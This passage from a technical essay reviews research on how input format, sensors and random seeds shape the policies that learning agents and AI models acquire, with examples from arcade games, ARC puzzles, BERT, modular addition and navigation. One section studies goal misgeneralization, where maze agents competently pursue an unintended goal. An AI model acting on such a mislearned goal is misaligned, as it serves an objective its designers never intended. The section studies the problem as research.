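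| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Discrete Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100.0% / 0.0% | 76.7% / 0.4% | 87.7% / 49.0% |
| Centred | 100.0% / 3.8% | 78.7% / 1.0% | 87.0% / 86.1% |
| Turned | 100.0% / 70.5% | 81.0% / 1.1% | 29.5% / 1.5% |
| Centred, turned and cropped | 99.9% / 62.9% | 65.7% / 22.0% | 85.5% / 86.4% |

(In a fourth game, Boulderdash, the agents barely learned to win even the training levels.)

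In Simple Zelda, the agent starts in the middle of a room without walls and must take a key to a door. The key and door were always to its left in training and to its right in the test. The agents with the fixed view had learned to go left. In an early version, even agents with a turned and cropped view learned this, because they could tell which way was left from the pixels of the rotated avatar. Ye and colleagues then replaced the avatar with a plain square in every experiment.

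However, the turned view isn't a pure re-encoding, because it hides the compass direction. A key on the left and a key on the right can produce the same picture if the agent faces opposite ways. Since the agents started each attempt facing a random direction, they had seen keys on every side of the picture by the end of training. The actions also turned with the picture, so "up" came to mean "forward". Cropping removes information too.

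Centring the view on the agent, with no other change, gives the clearest comparison because the actions stay the same and the edges of the level still show where the agent is, though scaling the picture to 84 by 84 pixels may lose some detail. In Discrete Solarfox, where the agent collects diamonds and has to avoid bullets and the edge of the map, centring left the training score almost unchanged but raised the score on new levels from 49.0% to 86.1%. It made little difference in the two Zelda games. Re-encoding can therefore change what an agent learns while barely changing its training score, though the effect depends on the game.

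### Masks and shuffled inputs

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and final scores run from −21 to 21. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, they trained agents on six kinds of input, including ordinary greyscale pixels, "object masks" that black out everything except the moving objects, and a list of numbers giving each object's position and other properties. All six kinds of agent reached the maximum score.

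The researchers then changed the opponent so that it stopped moving whenever the ball was heading for the agent. This should, if anything, make the game easier. The agents with object masks still scored 20.0 on average, but those with pixels scored −4.4 and those with the list of numbers lost every point. Agents with three other kinds of mask, which replace each object with a plain box, scored 8.3 to 12.4. Earlier work had found that Pong agents position their paddle mostly by watching the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the ball.

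A mask shows less detail than the full screen, but in Pong it mostly removes a plain background, so the agents given pixels had nearly all the information they needed to play the same way as those given masks. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masks, together with the convolutional network's bias towards nearby things, directed learning to the ball because the ball touches the agent's paddle. They cite Hermann and colleagues for the point that networks come to rely on the feature that is simplest to decode, even when another is more informative. The agents given a list of numbers are harder to compare with the others because they received two frames at a time instead of four.

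Masks do not help in every game. In Riverraid, a flying game, they removed the river from the picture, and the agents learned its course by playing. When the researchers changed the river's layout, the masked agents' scores fell from about 8,000 to below 3,000, while the scores of agents given only pixels fell from 7,849 to 6,689. The mask had removed information the agents needed, but this was not apparent in the original game, where they scored well.

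Designers can also make an agent less dependent on format. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built agents that tolerate having their inputs shuffled. Each input (one number or one image patch) goes to its own copy of a small network, and all the copies share the same parameters. An attention mechanism then combines their outputs into a weighted sum that does not depend on their order. No copy receives a label for its sensor, so each must infer its signal's meaning from how the signal changes as the agent acts. The agent could recover shortly after its inputs were rearranged during a pole-balancing attempt. A similar agent played Pong with the patches of the screen rearranged.

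This shows that sensitivity to input order is a property of particular architectures, not of learning in general. But the design covers only one family of re-encodings. Tolerating shuffled patches doesn't help an agent if someone replaces the picture with a list of coordinates.

### The same puzzles as text and as images

Many large AI models accept both text and images, so researchers can change the format without retraining the model. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group presented the same grids either as text, in rows of digits with one digit per colour, or as images.

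An early comparison, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), found that the image-reading version of GPT-4 did substantially worse than the text-only version. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025. On 480 test grids, o3 got 77.1% right from text and 5.6% from images. Claude got 60.2% from text and 5.2% from images, and Gemini got 66.0% and 4.2%. People, who saw only images, got 73%.

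The models struggled partly because they misread the images, often getting the size of the grid wrong. When o3 could write and run Python code, which it used to process the images, its score on images rose to 29.2%, while its score on text barely changed. We would expect this if the images contained the necessary information in a form the model could not use directly.

The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer, and sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. The table shows the results with Python available. The figures for intended rules from text are derived from the percentages the researchers report.

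| Model | Correct grids: text | Correct grids: images | Intended rules: text | Intended rules: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 57.3% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 57.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 23.5% |

For o3, the gap between text and images is 46 points on grids but only 17 on rules. With images, it often found the right rule but failed to produce the correct grid. With text, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

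Some of these unintended rules depended on the format. One puzzle asks the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the puzzle as text, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the numerical value of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colours have a numerical order only because the text represents them as digits. Still, averaged over the 16 concepts, unintended rules made up nearly as large a share of the rules that fitted the examples with images (27%) as with text (30%).

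A model may not have used the rule it stated, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The stated rules also vary between runs, which is a bigger problem for inferring strategies from them. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Nobody tested people on the text version, and they might have used the digits too.

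Newer models produce more correct grids, but a gap remains between getting the answer and grasping the rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the older benchmark on which ConceptARC builds. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the grids right. The models then took five other tests of each puzzle's rule, such as writing it as a program, repairing a faulty example and working backwards from an output. The five models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles, though some drop is inevitable when a model has to pass five tests instead of one. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) gave recent open-weight models 1,600 new puzzles as text, with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right but solved all ten for only 23.2% of the puzzles. These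 results don't show how well current models do with images.

### Does the format stop mattering at scale?

One might argue that format only affects how fast an agent learns, and that the differences disappear with enough data and a large enough network, as one hidden layer was enough in the room with the door. The theory partly supports this, because as 𝒱 grows to include every predictor, usable information approaches Shannon information, which no lossless re-encoding can change.

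More data can also help a lot. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch that processes the grids as patches of an image. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three examples of each puzzle and 77.4% with 24. The higher score beat every large language model they tested, although those models had only three examples of each puzzle. A low score on image-like input may therefore be due more to the number of examples than to the format.

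But more training removes a difference between two policies only if the training penalises one of them. Every agent in Simple Zelda won nearly all its training levels, and every agent in Pong had the maximum score. Another hundred million frames of the same levels would not penalise the agent that always goes left, but more varied levels would. According to Blüml and colleagues, earlier work found that agents do just as well on altered versions of Atari games when they train on those versions. However, a wider range of levels changes the set of starting conditions, which makes it a different task in the sense used here. When the task stays the same, the format can still determine which of several equally successful policies the agent learns.

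The game experiments used small networks, and Ye and colleagues expect larger ones to generalise better. There is less evidence on large models, but some of it suggests that training can increase their dependence on format. In a preliminary test, Mitchell's group replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with ten symbols such as "?" and "&", which loses no information. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%, averaged over two runs. The researchers' explanation is that the model had overfitted to ARC puzzles written with digits during training. If so, the extra training made the model better at the puzzles and more dependent on how they are written. The test covered only one model, with two runs per condition, and a model trained on many encodings of the same puzzles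 might not show the effect.

Scores can also depend on how software manages a model's context. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model's best score was 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. However, the two setups differ in what information the model retains as well as in the form of that information.

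## When two policies count as different

According to premise 2, most success criteria can be met by many policies. Read literally, this is almost trivially true. A policy gives an action for every combination of input and memory, including combinations that never come up in the task. Changing the action for one of those combinations produces a new policy with the same score. In the seven-cell corridor, for example, we could assign any action to the reading "cell 40". Nobody would call the result a radically different way of finding cell 3, so the premise needs a stricter standard of difference. There are at least four levels at which two policies can be the same.

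| Level | Two policies are the same if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | they do equally well by the success criterion | compare scores |
| Familiar behaviour | they act alike in every situation the task produces | compare paths |
| New behaviour | they also act alike in situations outside the task | change the environment |
| Internal computation | they get from input to action by the same steps | read out internal states, and alter them |

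Two policies with the same internal computation act alike everywhere, so they act alike in the task and get the same score on average. But the following cases show that policies with the same average score can act differently in the task, policies that act alike in the task can act differently elsewhere, and policies that act alike everywhere can differ in their internal computation. In each case the agents or networks receive the same kind of input, so the kind of input doesn't explain any difference between them.

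### A hundred runs of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, 100 times on the same examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

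On 9,815 new sentence pairs of the same kind, every run got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on 73% at most, so the runs behaved very similarly on familiar kinds of input, though not identically.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences that expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows from another if it contains only words from it. The shortcut fails when words trade places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. On five of the test's six main categories, however, the runs did about equally well. Whether two policies behave the same way in new conditions therefore depends on which conditions someone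 tries, and nobody can try them all.

This is an example of underspecification, where the training data and procedure don't determine which of several policies training will produce. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that runs that relied on the shortcut and runs that did better occupy separate "basins". Roughly, this means that if the parameters of one kind of network are gradually changed into those of the other, the networks in between perform worse than either.

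### Two features that mark one goal

Underspecification can also affect which goal an agent pursues. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent reliably went to the gem. This is known as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend when it faces new conditions.

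Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. They measured competence separately from preference, because an agent that simply can't find its way to an object has not misgeneralized. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random took 96. They measured preference as the share of mazes in which an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a line accidentally stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

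When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line while others still went to the gem, although the original result suggests that the agents had learned the goal's colour and ignored its shape. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices in training.

Their explanation involves how the agents receive colour. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent can learn to find the yellow line in either one, but only an agent that uses the green grid can also detect a green line. In later tests on a black background, agents that had to choose between a red line and a green line split about evenly. This choice accounted for only about half of the variation in how they chose between the yellow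 gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so the colour grid is only part of the explanation. One agent chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, possibly because it had also learned the shape.

Here the input format created the options, and chance decided between them. If the image had a single grid for yellowness, an agent could not rely on red alone. (The seed also determined which mazes an agent trained on, so "chance" includes some differences in experience.)

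### Policies that act identically

The BERT runs disagreed on some familiar examples, so their behaviour was never quite the same. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compared policies whose familiar behaviour was exactly the same. The Rashomon effect takes its name from a film by Akira Kurosawa that shows one crime from four conflicting perspectives. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the idea in 2001 for models that predict about equally well but rely on different features. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define a Rashomon set as

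R = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

where F is a class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, f\* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance. Membership requires only a nearly equal score. Gross and colleagues ask for more: their policies must act identically in the task and differ internally.

Identical behaviour is hard to verify when chance plays a part. In their experiment, a simulated taxi has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel, and new passengers appear at random in one of four places. Two copies of one policy can have different luck, and two different policies can match in every attempt that someone happens to watch. The researchers therefore compared each policy's induced Markov chain, which contains every state the taxi can reach under that policy and the probability of each next state. If the policy takes the action π(x) in state x, these probabilities are

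P_π(x′ | x) = P(x′ | x, π(x))

where P(x′ | x, u) is the probability that action u leads from x to x′. A program builds the chain by starting from the initial state, asking the policy for an action, adding every state that could follow, and repeating this for each new state. If two policies have the same chain, no number of attempts at the task will reveal a difference in where they go.

Gross and colleagues computed an optimal policy for making five deliveries and trained 100 networks, each with a different random seed, to copy that policy's action in every state. Eighty-two of the networks had identical chains and always made all five deliveries.

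To look for internal differences, they ranked each network's ten inputs by how strongly its output responds to small changes in them. The rankings differed between policies, often modestly. For example, some policies had fuel second and the taxi's x-coordinate third, while others reversed the two. A flag for whether the attempt is over comes first in every ranking they list, though it presumably never changes while there is still an action to choose. A network can therefore be sensitive to an input that plays no part in its decisions, so these rankings are weak evidence about how the policies work.

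A longer shift for the taxi gives stronger evidence that the policies differ. The table shows how often five of the identical policies made all their deliveries.

| Policy | 5 deliveries | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

None of the five policies ever made nine deliveries, although an optimal policy always makes ten. Some policy always makes ten deliveries using only actions that at least one of the five would choose in the same state, so the five can't all be making the same mistakes. Whether the differences in sensitivity explain the different failures remains open.

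### Clocks and pizzas

With the taxi, someone can always add another delivery, but some tasks have no new conditions to try because training can cover every possible input. One example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. With 59 numbers instead of 12, there are only 3,481 pairs to add, and a small network can learn to get them all right. Two such networks give the same answer for every pair, so they can differ only in how they compute it.

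Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two ways that neural networks add numbers modulo 59. In both, the network places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k determines how far apart consecutive numbers are. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score Q and picks the one with the highest score.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, because

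cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and there is a similar formula for the sine. The scores are

Q_clock = cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. On an ordinary clock face, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. For some pairs the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle still gives the right answer. The scores are

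Q_pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint exactly at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so averaging aliases these pairs even though their sums are different. The networks largely overcome this by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

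A network's architecture mostly determined which algorithm it learned. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which is easy with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different inputs. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as it increased. Only about a third of their single-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. The rest used other shapes, such as lines, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

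They told the two algorithms apart with three tests, shown here for one typical network of each kind.

| Test | Pizza | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance: how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry: how similarly the scores respond to changes in a and in b | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy after removing all but three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

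With a single circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts.

Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of a more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, remainders together determine a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller divisors as 91 can. But a neuron can respond to a group of numbers that are close together when counting around the circle in steps of a certain size,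 and groups based on several step sizes can have only the right answer in common. McCracken and colleagues found such neurons in clocks, in pizzas and in networks without attention. They compare the shared procedure to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which a programmer can write with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally. They downloaded trained clock and pizza networks from the original study and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both, the pairs of numbers formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding the two points together. A network that received the two points side by side instead of added together formed a torus (the surface of a ring)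 in four dimensions. They count this as the same family of solutions too, because the disc is a projection of the torus.

Tests on the outputs still find clocks, however. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines networks that learned addition modulo 31 under several learning rules, and reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run. This is far above 0.6, the threshold below which Zhong and colleagues classify a network as a pizza. Both findings could be right if later processing evens out a dependence on a − b in the first layer. The paper also warns against relying on how well a formula fits, because a set of functions that describes clocks explains 81% of the variation even in artificial pizza data.

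So the number of strategies for modular addition depends on the level of description. There is one if we describe the abstract procedure, at least two if we describe how the scores depend on the inputs, and many more if we count each choice of circles separately. Premise 2 is neither true nor false until someone specifies the level.

The right level of detail depends on what we need to predict. The abstract procedure is enough to predict an intact network's answers, because clocks and pizzas give the same ones. To predict what happens when someone removes a circle, we need to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza. For the argument about inputs and understanding, a description has to be detailed enough to separate policies that behave differently in new conditions. Treating all the BERT runs as one strategy because each gets 84% right would be too coarse.

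More data may reduce the number of competing solutions. Poiret and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy on five public datasets and found that the features that mattered became more similar across models as the sample grew. With fewer than 128 examples, they often differed. Most of the models were conventional statistical ones, though. A larger sample also can't separate two features that always occur together, like the colour and shape of the line in the maze.

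### Reading and altering internal states

Researchers can study an agent's internal computation by training a probe, a small predictor that estimates some fact about the world from the agent's internal states. A probe might estimate a navigation agent's position from the agent's memory. If it succeeds, the memory contains information about position in a form the probe can use. As with usable information in general, the result depends on which predictors are allowed, and a powerful probe may do much of the computation itself.

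A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information to choose actions, which the definition of a representation requires. Testing this requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters the internal state and checks whether the agent's output changes as expected. Removing circles from the modular-addition networks was one such intervention.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies a more selective version to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, using questions such as which month comes six months after August. The researchers start with a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity that the model computes, such as a sum, and search for a small part of the internal state that might carry it. They then copy that part from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. The best-performing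 part had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and ordinary sums.

The paper concludes that the model answers calendar questions with ordinary base-10 addition, even though they look ideal for a clock algorithm, and that the mechanism the paper located does not depend on a circle of months. Finding such a circle with a probe would therefore not have shown that the model adds angles. Interventions can also mislead, because they may put the network in a state it never produces itself, and its response to that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

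Researchers can also "stitch" two networks together by feeding the output of one network's early layers into the other's later layers. If the combination works, the later layers can use the early layers' output. The 2023 follow-up on the BERT runs used this test to compare runs that relied on the shortcut with runs that did better.

### Comparing agents with different inputs

These tests are harder to apply when the agents have different sensors, because one agent can't process the other's readings, so the comparison has to start from matched states of the world. Two agents behave alike if, from the same starting states, they produce the same sequences of states and actions with the same probabilities, whatever their sensors read. The taxi's Markov chain also consists of states of the world, so it could be used to compare agents with different sensors. If the agents have memory, each state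 in the chain must also include the memory's contents, which the comparison then ignores.

Comparing two agents from a single starting state may not be enough to tell them apart. In the seven-cell corridor, the agent with the position sensor and the agent whose sensor fires in cell 0 both take three steps right from cell 0 and then stop. From cell 2, the first agent takes one step right, while the second goes left to find the end of the corridor.

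Matching states can be hard because two agents may take such different routes that they rarely visit the same places. A researcher can put both in the same place, but an agent with memory acts on its history as well as its current reading, and a history that is normal for one agent may never occur for the other. The researcher has to choose a history for each agent, and the result may depend on that choice.

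Another problem with changing the environment is that only one of the agents may be able to detect the change. For instance, only the agent with the depth camera can detect a table in the robot's way from a distance. The two agents will probably behave differently, but this follows from premise 1 alone and doesn't show that they would use the same information differently. To learn more about their strategies, the researcher also needs changes that both agents can detect in time to respond, such as a different starting point or a target farther away.

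To compare internal states, researchers can probe both agents for the same fact about the world, or measure how similarly the agents represent the same set of situations (their representational alignment). Copying part of one agent's memory into the other's usually requires translating it first, and the translation can add errors or perform some of the computation itself.

### Differences between training runs as a baseline

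Suppose someone trains one maze agent on colour images and another on greyscale images, and only one of them heads for the green line. Two agents trained on colour images can differ just as much, so this result alone doesn't show that the input caused the difference. To attribute it to the input, the difference between agents with different inputs has to be larger than the difference between runs with the same input.

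To make this precise, choose a level and a measure of difference d at that level, such as the share of matched states in which two policies take different actions. Train several agents with input A and several with input B. Then calculate

effect of input = mean d(A, B) − ½ [mean d(A, A′) + mean d(B, B′)]

where A and A′ are two different agents with input A, and B and B′ are two with input B. If the input makes no difference to the policies that training produces, the result is zero apart from sampling error. This also gives "radically different" a usable meaning. At a given level, two inputs lead to radically different policies if agents with different inputs differ far more than agents with the same input do.

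*Grokking Can Be Steered* makes this kind of comparison for learning rules instead of inputs. On modular addition, networks trained under different rules agreed about as well as networks trained under one rule with different seeds. Without the comparison between seeds, any disagreement between networks trained under different rules might have looked like an effect of the rules.

With enough runs, even a tiny effect becomes statistically detectable, so the size of the effect matters too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of networks using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The clock and pizza architectures were about 0.02 apart, while both were 0.10 to 0.12 from a network that simply adds its inputs. All these differences were statistically significant, but they still describe clocks and pizzas as nearly the same.

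Scores also need a baseline, because part of the variation between runs comes from the test itself. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge sentence pairs. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but they estimated that unlimited test examples would reduce this to 0.21. Most of the apparent differences between runs therefore came from the limited choice of test examples. For the larger model, the figure fell only from 2.24 to 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality between runs.

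Some evidence on input format looks weaker by this standard. In the arcade-game study, centring the view helped a lot in Discrete Solarfox, but the study trained only three agents per view, which gives only a rough idea of how much agents with the same view differ. Small samples also miss rare outcomes. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. They consider such experiments infeasible on the largest AI models, so an explanation of one such model's behaviour might not hold if its developer retrained it with a different seed.

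## Experiments with one task, one set of actions and different sensors

A direct test of premise 4 would train several agents with each sensor, keep the task, actions and training method the same, check that the scores match, and then measure how the agents behave. Hardly any experiment does all of this. Usually something besides the sensor changed, or the agents with the better sensor also scored higher, which makes a difference in behaviour unsurprising.

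### Crossing a house without sight

The blind navigation agent and the agent with a depth camera arrive about equally often (95.1% and 94.0%, a gap within the margin of error), but the blind agent takes less direct routes. Wijmans and colleagues score routes with a measure called SPL. A failed attempt scores 0. A successful one scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the agent's own route, so an agent that travels twice as far as it needs to scores 50%. The blind agent averages 62.9% and the agent with the camera 83.0%.

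The blind agent spends most of each attempt near a wall, even though the reward in training favoured quick arrival and straighter routes that stay clear of walls are quicker. "Bug" algorithms, which also navigate with only a position sensor, head straight for the target until they hit a wall, then follow the wall until they get round it. Their main difficulty is choosing between left and right, so the researchers gave one version the correct choice every time. It reached every target, but its SPL was only 46.0%. The learned policy therefore does more than follow walls, and the position sensor alone doesn't determine the strategy.

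The blind agent has in effect learned to sense collisions from position readings alone, and its memory keeps track of them. A linear classifier given only the memory can detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action ended in a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers are enough for 96%.

The researchers think the agent follows walls because it can find obstacles only by bumping into them and because it doesn't know the house, since its coordinates start from zero wherever an attempt begins. To test the second reason, they trained the same kind of agent in a single house with a fixed origin, and repeated this in three houses. These agents didn't follow walls. They always reached the goal in the house they had trained in, by almost the shortest route (an SPL of 99%), but never reached it in new houses.

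I count this as a change of input as well as a change of environment. Both kinds of agent receive the same seven numbers, but in the usual set-up "two metres east of the start" could be almost any spot in any house. With a fixed origin and a single house, each position reading corresponds to one place, so the network can store the layout in its parameters during training instead of discovering it during the attempt. This is a better comparison than the one with the depth camera, because the same team used the same network and training procedure for both agents. But it changes both the origin and the number of houses. Training an agent in one house, with coordinates that start afresh on each attempt, would help to separate the two effects.

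The depth-camera comparison has bigger problems. The agent with the camera trained in a larger set of houses, which could partly explain why it takes shorter routes. Wijmans and colleagues also measured wall-following only in their own agents, so we don't know how close the agent with the camera keeps to the walls.

### What the blind agent remembers

Without memory, the blind agent almost never reaches its goal. When the researchers limited a trained agent to its most recent readings, its performance improved with the number of readings up to about 1,000, or some 89 metres of travel. A trained agent whose memory is cut off faces a situation it never trained for, so they also trained agents with limited memory from the start. Even with 256 steps of memory, the most that was practical to train, these agents did worse than those with unlimited memory.

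They then gave a second blind agent the final memory of a first one that had reached its target. The second agent had the same starting place and target, and had been through its own training, in which it could learn to use such memories. Its SPL was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. Some of that gain doesn't come from the memory's contents, partly because the test leaves out attempts in which the first agent failed. A fairer comparison is with second agents that received an empty memory or one produced by an untrained network. Agents with the real memory scored 13 points higher on SPL than either group, and 4 points higher on success.

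The transplant worked equally well for the trip back from the target to the start. The second agent also took shortcuts through places where the first had never been, so it wasn't just replaying a route. On short trips of up to about five metres, a second agent could often complete the trip with the transplanted memory and no position readings.

A blind agent with a good memory of the house gets about the same SPL as the agent with a camera. This suggests that much of the blind agent's shortfall comes from not knowing the house in advance rather than from training in fewer houses.

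To see what the memory holds, the researchers trained another network to draw a floor plan from it, covering everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true open floor overlap by the total area the two cover together. Plans drawn from a trained agent's memory scored 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans from an untrained network's memory. Detours are mostly missing from the memory. In a sample of 216 attempts, 62% contained at least one loop that led nowhere, and a decoder that recovers the agent's past positions did worse on these loops than on the rest of the path.

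It is unclear whether an agent with a camera also keeps a map. The researchers tried to draw floor plans from the memory of a depth-camera agent (not the one in the score comparison) and got mixed results. On the overlap measure, plans from its memory scored 40.1%, while plans from an untrained network's memory scored 42.9%. On a second measure, which weights open floor and obstacles equally, the trained agent scored higher, 61.8% against 53.1%. The researchers conjecture that an agent with a camera has easier ways to solve the task, so it has less need to learn mapping. If that's right, the agent with more information builds the poorer map, but the evidence is thin. An agent with a camera might also keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect to which, and fill in the details by looking.

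Later studies say more about what navigation agents remember than about how sensors affect their memory. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), agents with a recurrent memory ran the same random maze several times. After each success, the researchers put the agent back at the start without resetting its memory, and its routes got shorter over successive attempts. This resembles the transplant, except that the agent keeps its own memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) examined agents that forage for food and found that a linear decoder could recover an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. For the blind navigators, decoding future positions worked only over short ranges, such as 10 steps. At longer ranges it failed mainly where the agent had to backtrack, since an agent that could foresee a dead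 end would not walk into it. Neither 2025 study compares agents with different sensors, so the central comparison still depends on the 2023 work.

### Inspecting a spacecraft

A much better controlled experiment comes from Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulation, a small spacecraft has to fly around another one and inspect 99 points on its surface. A point counts once it is in view and the Sun is shining on it. The agent fires thrusters along three axes, each forwards, backwards or not at all. It always receives its own position and velocity. On top of that, it can have up to three additional "sensors":

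- a count of the points it has inspected so far
- the angle of the Sun
- a pointer towards the nearest cluster of uninspected points

The three sensors can be combined into eight sets, from none to all three. The researchers trained ten agents with each set and ran each trained agent 100 times. The table shows averages over the middle half of the results, so that outliers don't distort them. Velocity change is the total of all the speed changes the thrusters produce, and it serves as a proxy for fuel use.

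| Added sensors | Points inspected | Attempts with all 99 | Velocity change (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 83% | 13.6 |
| Sun angle, pointer | 98.3 | 71% | 3.2 |
| All three | 96.8 | 48% | 5.2 |
| Pointer | 96.3 | 58% | 9.5 |
| Count, pointer | 92.4 | 28% | 4.8 |
| Sun angle | 90.9 | 16% | 8.2 |
| Count | 90.1 | 4% | 56.3 |
| Count, Sun angle | 85.8 | 0% | 52.8 |

The agents in the first two rows come closer than any others in this literature to being equally competent with different inputs. They inspect almost the same number of points, but the agents without added sensors use about four times as much fuel and take nearly twice as long. The agents without added sensors are the best of the eight groups if success requires inspecting all 99 points, but the agents with the Sun angle and the pointer are the best if fuel also counts, as it does in the reward.

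The count sensor makes agents much worse. They could ignore it, but training didn't find a policy that did. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the count helped in the first million of five million training steps, but in some of the sets learning had stalled by two million. An extra input can therefore change which policy an agent learns, even when the agent would have done better without it. This is quite strong evidence for premise 3, but it isn't evidence about equally competent agents.

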